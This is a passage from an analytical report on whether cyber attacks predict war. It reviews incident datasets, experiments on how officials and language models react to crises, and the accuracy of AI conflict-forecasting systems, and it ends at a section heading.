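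The traffic is also weak evidence of who was responsible. FireEye could record only the first server that an infected computer contacted, and attackers often route messages through several countries. Geers and colleagues did not try to identify the attackers, and they acknowledged that some of the traffic probably came from ordinary criminals. According to Peters (2014, *FireEye*), some of Geers's colleagues objected that it was dangerous to suggest a correlation without knowing the content or source of the traffic.

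Geers replied that volume alone can be informative, as when reporters notice a lot of pizzas going to the White House late at night. That is a fair point, but a high volume is informative only when compared with the volume at quiet times. The team, whose work Geers called "just a baby step" at the time, started with two conflicts and looked for rises in traffic. Thompson said he wanted to compare a whole year of data with every world event in that year, which would have revealed the false alarms.

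### Microsoft's matching attacks

Microsoft had better data than FireEye on who was attacking whom. In 2022, it described Russian intrusions in Ukraine as happening "in concert with kinetic military action". Its April report counted more than 237 operations by at least six Russia-aligned groups, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Coordinating Cyberattacks With Military Strikes in Ukraine* (2022).

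The evidence for coordination was mostly that hackers and soldiers hit similar targets at about the same time. In the first week of the invasion, for example, hackers attacked a major Ukrainian broadcaster on the same day that the Russian military announced it would destroy "disinformation" targets and hit a television tower in Kyiv with a missile. Bajak (2022), in *Russian hackers were preparing for cyberattack on Ukraine*, reported that nearly half of the destructive cyberattacks hit critical infrastructure, often during bomb or missile attacks.

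In a war this intense, some cyber attacks will coincide with military strikes on similar targets by chance. According to a passage quoted in *Microsoft Issues Report of Russian Cyberattacks against Ukraine* (Schneier, 2022), there were nearly 40 destructive cyber attacks in the 45 days from 23 February to 8 April. If Russian forces bombed something in the same category as the hackers' target on one day in three, about 13 of the 40 cyber attacks would coincide with a matching strike even without coordination. Convincing evidence of coordination would require many more matches than that.

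Outsiders would need a full list of the attacks to run this test. CyberScoop reported that critics, among them the cybersecurity scholar Thomas Rid, faulted a Microsoft report on the war for making bold claims with too little data. Many thought it overstated how closely Russia had coordinated its hackers and soldiers. They also pointed out that Microsoft could profit from presenting itself as a defence against Russian attacks.

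Microsoft later found the same pattern in Russia's October 2022 campaign against Ukrainian infrastructure, in which missiles and destructive cyber attacks hit the same sectors, including energy, water and transport. But the company acknowledged in Foreign Policy's *Digital Front Lines* that it could not know what the Russian military and its hackers had said to each other.

Kostyuk and Gartzke were not persuaded by the April report, and argued in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion* that truly coordinated attacks would have misdirected Ukrainian forces or disabled their equipment, and that the actual damage was slight. This is a good argument against the military value of the hacking but a weaker one against its value as a warning, because hackers can time an attack to help an invasion and still achieve little.

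All but one of those 45 days came after the invasion had begun, so even if Microsoft is right about the coordination, a forecaster can learn little from it about warning signs.

### What the datasets can't show

The most basic problem with this research is that it studies wars already under way. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* argues that the wider debate has often failed to separate hacking before a battle from hacking during it. Suppose a state's hackers triple their attacks a week before every invasion and keep up that pace until the war ends. The increase would be an excellent warning, but a study that began on the first day of fighting would find no connection, because the hacking would not change when the fighting did.

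The opposite mistake is also possible. An attacker's hackers might stay completely quiet before a war to preserve surprise, then coordinate closely with its soldiers once the war has begun and there is no surprise left to lose.

Dates are often wrong as well. Clipea notes that datasets often date an incident by the day somebody first detected it, even if the operation lasted for months. If hackers break into a ministry in December and defenders find them in March, an invasion in February will seem to come before the hack. Wars make this worse because they prompt people to search their networks, so discoveries surge just after the fighting starts, and some are of much older intrusions.

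Datasets of cyber incidents lack secret operations, and these gaps are probably not random. Volunteers who deface a website want publicity, but a government that gets into an enemy's air defences wants to hide it, and the victim may keep quiet too. The datasets are therefore likely to contain many weak indicators and few of the strongest ones. Clipea cites a review that found that 75–85% of cyber attacks on Ukraine were denial-of-service attacks and only 2–3% were highly destructive wipers, so a study that gives every attack equal weight will mostly measure nuisance attacks.

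Late attribution can make hacking look like a better warning than it was. If a war follows an attack, investigators have more reason to identify the people behind it, and governments have more reason to name them. A dataset updated years later will list the January 2022 wiper as Russian, though Microsoft could not link it to any known group at the time. A similar attack in a crisis that ended peacefully may still have no known author. Researchers who count only attributed incidents would find more of them before wars than before peaceful outcomes, even if the true rates were equal.

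Stricter attribution causes a different error. Kostyuk and Zhukov treated responsibility as undisputed only if the hackers claimed it themselves, so they had to mark the Armageddon espionage campaign as disputed, although several governments and security companies had blamed Russia.

Researchers also use the word "escalation" differently. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) classifies 33 of 54 publicly documented cyber campaigns between 2007 and 2025 (61%) as escalatory. Two people coded the cases independently and agreed almost perfectly. Their criteria were the campaign's impact, its ties to a state, its connection to a crisis and how long it lasted. None of these requires military action to follow, so the 61% is not the share of campaigns that led to fighting.

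Finally, there are very few wars to study. Of the 11 outbreaks in the earlier table, only one, in Venezuela, followed a major attack that a government had blamed on the future attacker. The standard 95% confidence interval for one case in 11 runs from 0.2% to 41%. If such attacks occur in 3% of quiet periods, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 14, so a cyber attack could be strong evidence either for or against a coming war.

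### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start from crises rather than from wars or cyber incidents. Researchers would take a list of crises compiled by others, including those that ended peacefully, and look for disruptive attacks in a fixed period before each outcome. The people recording the attacks should not know how each crisis ended. They should note who attacked whom, how serious the damage was, and what the public or the victim's government knew on each day.

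The researchers would then make two sets of forecasts. The first would use troop movements, evacuations, threats and other signs visible at the time. The second would use these plus the cyber attacks. If the second set were no more accurate on crises not used to build the model, the attacks would have added nothing useful.

There may already have been enough crises to show whether major cyber attacks are a strong indicator of war. At the historical rate of about five a year, there should have been about 130 crises between 2000 and 2026. If 17% of them reached full-scale war, about 22 became wars and 108 did not. If major cyber attacks came before 60% of the wars and occurred in 20% of the other crises, a study would find them in about 13 of the 22 crises that became wars and 22 of the 108 that did not. That difference is much too large to be due to chance.

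A weak indicator would be harder to detect. If attacks came before only 30% of the wars, the result would be about 7 in 22, compared with the same 22 in 108. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Researchers could add smaller clashes to get more cases, but they would then be testing whether hacking warns of border skirmishes rather than invasions.

No published study seems to meet all these conditions, and in 2026 Clipea still described the order of cyber and conflict events across countries as insufficiently explored. Maness and Valeriano checked which type of event came first, but they had only one case that might count as a success. Kostyuk and Gartzke tested the order statistically for all rivals, in both crises and quiet years. Neither study separates military build-ups that end in war from those that don't.

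## Experiments on how people and AI models read cyber attacks in a crisis

A cyber attack works as a warning only if someone treats it as one. Historical cases rarely show how much an attack changed an official's mind, because troop movements, threats and intelligence reports arrive at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same crisis, add a cyber attack to one version and compare the answers. In most such experiments, however, researchers ask participants what they would do about the attack rather than whether they think war is coming.

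### Cyber attacks and physical attacks with the same effects

For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how they would respond to an attack on a US power plant. The attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, according to Fischerkeller's description of the study. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same consequences. They were reluctant to use force even after a cyber attack that killed thousands, according to a summary in Good Authority. The gap remained when people judged the attacks to be similar in magnitude, according to Valeriano and Jensen's *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*.

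Nobody is sure why people respond less forcefully to cyber attacks than to conventional ones. *Responding to Uncertainty* points out that cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism provoke similar psychological reactions, so the explanation can't simply be that cyber attacks frighten people less. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favour retaliation in kind, and support going further as damage and deaths increase.

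*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), an experiment with 2,025 Americans, found less support for retaliation when it was less certain who was behind the attack. The size of the effect depended on which country was suspected.

But willingness to retaliate is a poor measure of what people expect to happen next. Someone who opposes bombing a country over a cyber attack may still think that country is about to invade, and may want troops on alert.

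### Cyber attacks during a crisis

Valeriano and Jensen's experiment was closer to the situation a warning analyst faces. They gave 400 people briefing papers, modelled on those of the US National Security Council, about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple. Half the participants believed that the rival was using cyber operations in the crisis, and half did not. Within each half, 100 people could choose cyber operations in response and 100 could not. Participants stated their first reaction before choosing specific measures. The table combines the groups with and without cyber options.

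| First reaction | Rival hacking suspected (200 people) | No rival hacking suspected (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 85 | 85 |
| Respond proportionally | 97 | 102 |
| Escalate | 8 | 12 |
| Don't know yet | 10 | 1 |

When hacking was suspected, the same number of people wanted to de-escalate and slightly fewer wanted to escalate. The clearest change was that the number who were unsure rose from 1 to 10. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

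Both totals are 85 because suspected hacking had equal and opposite effects on two groups. It cut the number who wanted to de-escalate from 57 to 41 in 100 among people who could hack back, and raised it from 28 to 44 in 100 among people who couldn't.

The specific measures they then chose hint at a tougher response when hacking was suspected. In that case, 85 of the 200 picked at least one measure from the more forceful half of the scale, compared with 69 when hacking was not suspected. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

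None of these figures measures whether participants took the hacking as a sign of war, since people who expected an attack might want either to mobilise or to de-escalate.

The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports similar restraint in an online survey of 800 people, in which about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred escalatory offensive options. In related games, players playing China's leaders tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically rather than launch cyber attacks.

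Government experts were cautious for a different reason. Schneider studied six crisis games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, in which 150 to 200 American officials and experts took part. In five of the six, according to Fischerkeller, players launched cyber attacks only after striking with conventional weapons. Some players feared that a cyber attack could lead to nuclear war, and one said cyber was "different psychologically".

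If foreign leaders think the same way, disruptive attacks will usually come too late to warn of a war. American officials who would hack a rival only after the shooting had started may also assume that a rival who hacks them before any fighting has already decided to go to war. This mirror imaging would be a mistake with any state that uses hacking for routine pressure, as Russia did in Ukraine for years.

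### Who trusts a machine's advice

An official may also learn about a threat from software that sorts the evidence and recommends a conclusion. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such advice more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it despite evidence that the software is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

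People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice question wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle as automation bias among people who know a little about AI. But participants may have had good reason to change their answers. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice questions right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to ignore advice.

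Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier questions, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public.

Those percentages combine rounds with right advice and rounds with wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated error rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. The cadets had the lower rate even though wrong advice would have contradicted a correct answer more often for them, since they got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public.

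The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably don't reflect widespread distrust of machines, because they likely include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so if every counted case were a real rejection, people would have rejected correct advice roughly nine times out of ten. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

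Descriptions of testing influenced the cadets more than the type of adviser did. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. In this experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, although relying on a test record is generally sensible. A government that buys a warning system could also be misled by test results if the supplier's tests do not resemble a real crisis.

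Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the comparison can't prove it because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets took part in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used AI chatbots. The experiment also measured only what happens when a machine gives wrong advice. It could not show whether people fail to act because a machine gives no warning, which is how over-reliance would contribute to a missed attack.

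### Language models as leaders in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one language model lead eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with no prior incident, and others began after one country had invaded another or carried out a cyber attack on it.

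This design directly shows the effect of adding a cyber attack. The table gives average escalation scores over ten runs. A de-escalating action scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60, so a higher total means more aggressive behaviour.

| Model | No incident | Cyber attack | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 17.8 | 21.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
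| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 17.6 | 20.0 |

The opening cyber attack raised the escalation score for two models and lowered it for three. Only Llama-2-Chat's change was clearly larger than the random variation between runs. An invasion raised all five scores, but by only 1.4 points on average. The choice of model made a much larger difference, since GPT-3.5 scored more than four times as high as Claude 2.0 with no incident. The models did not consistently treat a cyber attack as a reason to escalate. But they barely reacted to an invasion either, so the result is weak evidence about cyber attacks in particular.

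In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed how much such results depend on the set-up by rerunning the version without an opening incident on a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, cut the average score by 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%, though this added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results also mean that whoever writes the instructions can largely determine how aggressive the advice will be.

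### Newer models in 2025 and 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew.

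Deadlines greatly changed the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. A model's advice in a crisis may therefore depend heavily on whether it is told there is a deadline.

In Payne's games, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The opponent saw the action but did not know it was unintended, much as the victim of a cyber attack sees the damage without knowing the attacker's purpose. Payne did not compare crises with and without a cyber attack.

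In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested consistency on a much larger scale. They gave 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and repeated every question five times with the answer options in random order. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models had to choose whether a nuclear-armed state should hold back, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

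All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The share was 13% for Gemini and 42% for DeepSeek. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be completely different. The temperature was set fairly high, at 1 throughout, which may explain part of this inconsistency. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, because Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

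The models' choices depended heavily on which country they advised. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, older models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two benchmarks used different scenarios, so the reversal may not reflect a change in the models. Some differences between countries may also be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

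Neither Elbaum and Panter nor Jensen and colleagues varied a cyber incident, so the only direct evidence of how a cyber attack affects a model's choices in a simulated crisis comes from Rivera and colleagues, who used models from 2023.

### Students, the public and models as stand-ins for officials

Most of these experiments included few real officials. Valeriano and Jensen's 400 participants included 213 students, 100 members of the military and 40 government officials. About ten officials saw each version of the crisis, too few to show whether officials react differently from students. The West Point results suggest that differences between groups can be large, since wrong AI advice caused less than half as many errors among cadets as among members of the public.

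Models are even less reliable substitutes. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whose work Payne summarises, gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has no human answers for comparison, so it can show how models differ from one another but not which behaves most like an official.

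Experiments could not show whether cyber attacks predict war, even with a perfect sample of officials, because the researchers decide when the attack happens and what follows it. The likelihood ratio, which compares how often cyber attacks occur when military action is coming with how often they occur when it is not, depends on what real attackers do.

Experiments could measure the likelihood ratio that officials implicitly assign to a cyber attack, meaning the factor by which it raises their odds of war. Researchers would randomly split officials into two groups, show both the same military build-up, add a cyber attack for one group, and ask everyone for the probability of war within 90 days. If the average estimates were 30% without the attack and 45% with it, the implied ratio would be about 1.9. That would be defensible, because the Russian build-ups of 2021 and 2022 supported a ratio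 of no more than 2. An increase from 30% to 80% would imply a ratio of about 9 and suggest that officials were reading far more into the attack than the record justifies.

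## AI systems for warning of war and how well they forecast

Governments have used computers to weigh signs of war since at least the 1980s, when the Soviet RYaN system looked for preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Current systems take in far more material, and some use language models. They typically collect reports, images and network data, turn them into dated events, look for unusual activity, estimate a probability and alert an analyst. A cyber incident can add information to this process, but the software can miss it, count it twice or misdate it.

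### From raw reports to an alert

Much of the data for these systems still comes from people. ACLED, the database of political violence, pays about 150 researchers worldwide, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is adding analysis of images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras to a "prediction hub" for Germany's defence ministry.

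AI warning systems get data on cyber incidents from press reports, hackers' announcements and internet traffic measurements. Traffic data can show within minutes that a network has failed, but not why. Press reports may name a culprit, but they arrive later and are not available everywhere. Riedl and Runge (2025), in *Cyber Threats and Crisis Early Warning*, note that cyber data slightly over-represent English-speaking countries, and that countries with a freer press are more likely to discuss publicly who attacked them. Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are making social media less useful for prediction.

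The system then has to turn each report into an event with a date, a place, an attacker and a target. Hybrid War Tracker's *Weekly Brief* (2026) for 16–22 November shows the errors that can occur when nobody checks this step. The website's software drew on 57 reports, and according to the brief, no human editor reviewed them individually. Two of the brief's eight key incidents are the same Russian missile and drone incursion into Poland on 20 November. One entry puts the crash near Rzeszów and the other near Biłgoraj, which may be why the software did not merge them. Another entry describes a drone crash in Romania, but its source dates from 20 August.

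Both mistakes would distort a forecast. The duplicate would turn one event into two pieces of evidence. The Romanian entry would make November look more tense than it was and invalidate any calculation of lead time.

None of the eight incidents is a cyber attack. The closest is an arson attack that destroyed 11 Starlink satellite antennas near Sofia. A warning system that relied on this list would record no cyber incidents for the week, and its users couldn't tell whether none had occurred or the software had ranked them too low to include.

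Human-checked datasets of cyber incidents also disagree. Riedl and Runge compared the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), with 3,414 events, the Cyber Operations Tracker, with 917, and a University of Maryland database, with 14,557. When they tried to match incidents across all three by start date alone, they found no matches. The datasets also differ on who was responsible. For a February 2021 attack that flooded Ukrainian government websites with traffic, EuRepoC lists Russian attackers, while the Maryland database lists no attacker. For a November 2020 attack on India's power grid, the Maryland database lists a Chinese group, while EuRepoC lists the attacker as unknown. A system's estimate of how often China hacks India therefore depends on which dataset it uses.

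The next step is to decide which counts are unusual, commonly by measuring how many standard deviations a count lies above its average. This works badly for cyber incidents because they are so rare in the data. In EuRepoC, 99.76% of country-days (one country on one day) have no incident, the average is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.079, so a single incident is almost 13 standard deviations above the average. That would practically never happen in data that followed a bell curve, but it happens to the average country about once every 13 months. An alarm designed for a bell curve would therefore go off at every recorded incident.

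Ukraine has the opposite problem, because attacks there come in bursts. Riedl and Runge found a correlation of about 0.4 between one week's incident count and the previous week's. A single burst could set off the alarm several weeks in a row, and an analyst might mistake these alarms for independent warnings.

Many systems estimate probabilities with a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether more than 25 people died in fighting last month. A cyber incident affects the estimate only if the model has an input for it and has learned from past cases to give it weight. Very few wars have followed a major cyber attack, so the model may learn to give such attacks no weight or learn a rule that fits only Ukraine. A language model can use written reports of an attack without a special input, but it may count the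 attack several times if several articles describe it.

Finally, the system alerts an analyst when the estimate passes a threshold. United Nations University warns that such systems often produce probabilities without explanations. An analyst who learns that the chance of war has risen from 4% to 12% needs to know why. The new figure adds nothing if it rose because of a cyber attack that the analyst has already taken into account, and the analyst should ignore it if it rose because the data supplier changed its coverage.

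It is hard to find out whether such alerts improve decisions. The British, German and Canadian governments use forecasts from the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), according to *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which runs the system with Uppsala University. But the developers rarely learn how governments use the forecasts, because the subject is politically sensitive. One partner, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, is working with the developers on a procedure that would feed the forecasts into its decisions automatically. A forecast can also change what it predicts. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that a prediction of unrest may tempt a government to crack down in advance.

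### Measuring forecasts of rare events

The most intuitive measure of a forecast, the percentage of correct answers, is almost useless when war is rare. Three others are more informative:

- Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be right.
- Recall is the share of wars for which the system raised an alarm.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if war happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.

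As a formula, with p for each forecast, o for each outcome and N for the number of forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Suppose 10 of 1,000 periods end in war. One model always gives war a 0% chance. Another raises 40 alarms, six of them correct, and gives a 15% chance of war with each alarm and 0.4% otherwise. A third raises the same alarms but gives a 60% chance of war with each.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
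|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 99.0% | No alarms | 0% | 0.0100 |
| 40 alarms at 15% | 96.2% | 15% | 60% | 0.0091 |
| The same alarms at 60% | 96.2% | 15% | 60% | 0.0172 |

The model that never warns of war is 99% accurate but useless. The 15% model is less accurate, but it warns of six out of ten wars and has a slightly better Brier score. The 60% model warns of the same wars, but its Brier score is much worse because its probabilities are too high. Precision and recall don't measure that error, so a buyer should also ask for a Brier score.

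Real conflict data are just as lopsided. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) that 87% of country-months have no deaths in fighting. VIEWS also divides the map into squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator, and 99% of the monthly observations for those squares record no deaths.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example of low precision. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares along the border between Kenya and Somalia. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted that many in eight squares. Seven squares actually had that many, so the precision of VIEWS was at most 37%. One stretch of border over six months can't show which model is better overall. But the VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence, and that explanation for its low precision applies more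 widely.

### Why new wars are harder to predict than old ones

Forecasts that copy the current month's list of conflicts are often accurate, because most wars continue from one month to the next. Suppose that 40 of 200 countries have fighting this month. Next month it continues in 38 of them, stops in two and starts in one that was at peace. A model that repeats this month's list is 98.5% accurate, with a precision of 95% and a recall of 97%, but it misses the only new conflict.

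Last month's death toll in a war reflects conditions that keep the war going, such as armies in the field and grievances on both sides. Before a new war, the toll is zero, as it is in countries that will stay at peace. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) therefore argues that models built on past violence cannot predict when new conflicts will appear. To predict them, models need data on something that changes before the fighting starts.

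In the VIEWS team's first competition, entrants had to predict changes in the number of deaths from October 2020 to March 2021. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) reported in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that models could beat a simple baseline, and that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. Hegre and colleagues later reported that most of the models did worse than one that always predicted no change. Both can be true if only a few models did better than the baseline. According to both accounts, even sophisticated models still missed outbreaks or sudden changes.

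For the second competition, 13 teams had to give probabilities for different numbers of deaths rather than a single figure. A single figure can hide the danger. A 1% chance of 120 deaths has the same average, 1.2, as an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numbers:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

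F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths, and y is the actual number. The expression in square brackets equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for "at most zero deaths", "at most one death" and so on.

This score gives little credit for warning of a rare war. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an expected score of 1.188, while one that gives no deaths a 100% probability has an expected score of 1.200, only 1% worse. A modest improvement in the estimate for a war that kills thousands every month changes the average score far more.

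PRIO reported in February 2025 that its own simple benchmark, Conflictology, was ahead of every team at both the country and the local level in the interim ranking of the competition, which was due to run until June. For each country, the benchmark treats the death tolls of the past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes. It gives a country with no deaths in those months a zero chance of any, so the leading country-level forecast could not have warned of a new war in a peaceful country.

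Models that use news coverage might predict outbreaks of war better, because reporters cover disputes before fighting starts. One entrant, ConflictForecast, combined records of past violence with 15 topics that an algorithm extracted from more than six million newspaper articles. A cyber attack could affect its forecast only through reporting on the attack. ConflictForecast ranked behind the benchmark in February 2025, but the ranking depended heavily on continuing wars, so it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts new ones.

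Scognamillo told The Economist in May 2026 that his team considered only three public models useful, including VIEWS and ACLED's CAST, and only where fighting had already begun. He said all of them appeared unreliable for new conflicts. CAST had its best-known success in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal gangs were already fighting. It correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings there in July 2023.

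These models are also trained mostly on data from civil wars, which are far more common than wars between states. A good record in Somalia or Ceará is weak evidence that a model could foresee one government's attack on another.

### The judgment of April 2025

In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found no AI system that could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. They wrote the paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, after interviewing officials, academics and companies in both countries.

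One of the two reasons they gave was a lack of good data. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but a war is not just a larger version of an ordinary dispute. Most collections of conflict data contained a few dozen to a few hundred cases, often recorded inconsistently, and they hoped for tens of thousands, covering all kinds of conflict and instability. At Clauset's long-run rate, collecting even 1,000 cases of war between states would take about 1,900 years.

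The other reason was that wars depend on the decisions of individuals, who may be impulsive, opportunistic or deliberately deceptive. Even excellent secret intelligence may not reveal what a leader intends. Someone no agency is watching can also set off a crisis, as a Tunisian fruit seller did by setting himself on fire before the Arab Spring.

Balakrishnan and colleagues thought AI could still track the conditions that make war more likely, even if it could not predict when a war would start. Officials may learn little from this, however. A model that rates Niger as less stable than Denmark over the next two years is probably right, but officials would already expect that. Tools that try to forecast particular events, for example around Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait, often look only a week or less ahead.

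### Language models and the best human forecasters

Language models have improved a great deal since that report. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, draws its questions from datasets, including ACLED's conflict records, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

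Metaculus runs a separate contest between bots and its professional forecasters. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

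In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Robert de Neufville, the superforecaster who at first doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that they had come close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the tournament results support his judgment.

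Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity, though it has an obvious interest in doing so because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in July 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating their estimates. It also objects that many questions concern matters such as football and temperature records rather than new geopolitical dangers. The Metaculus contest largely answers the objection about old human forecasts, but the objection about the questions is harder to dismiss.

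AI systems may also copy their forecasts from prediction markets. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. If a market puts the chance of war at 40% and an AI that has seen the price gives the same figure, an official has only one independent forecast. It is unclear how much the newest systems copy market prices.

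The headline results combine questions about conflict with others about share prices, elections or sport, so they don't measure how well a system predicts wars. A system could match superforecasters overall but be better or worse than them at predicting invasions. New wars are also so rare that a few months of questions would contain very few of them.

Officials who want to know what a cyber attack implies also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a blockade of Taiwan would be if hackers cut off the island's electricity, and how likely it would be if they didn't. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as top humans on traditional questions but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the two cases occurs, and nobody finds out what would have happened in the other.

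### Does the judgment still hold?

The 2025 judgment needs some revision. Its point about scarce data applies less to a language model than to a random forest, because a language model doesn't have to learn about war from a table of a few dozen cases. It can read histories of past crises, news about the present one and experts' arguments about both, much as a human forecaster does. After the 2026 results, it isn't safe to assume that people can spot a new conflict more efficiently than AI, as some experts in the 2025 report said they could.

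An AI system that forecasts as well as the best people would still miss some wars and raise some false alarms. The Metaculus community's forecasts for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have, and de Neufville misjudged what Putin wanted. Reading public information faster also would not give an AI system better access to a plan that a few people discuss in private.

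The conclusion that no system reliably predicts flashpoints therefore still seems right for new wars between states. But the evidence now supports the narrower claim that an AI forecaster can give a government probabilities about as accurate as a skilled person's, and for many more countries at once.

### The Rhombus Power forecast

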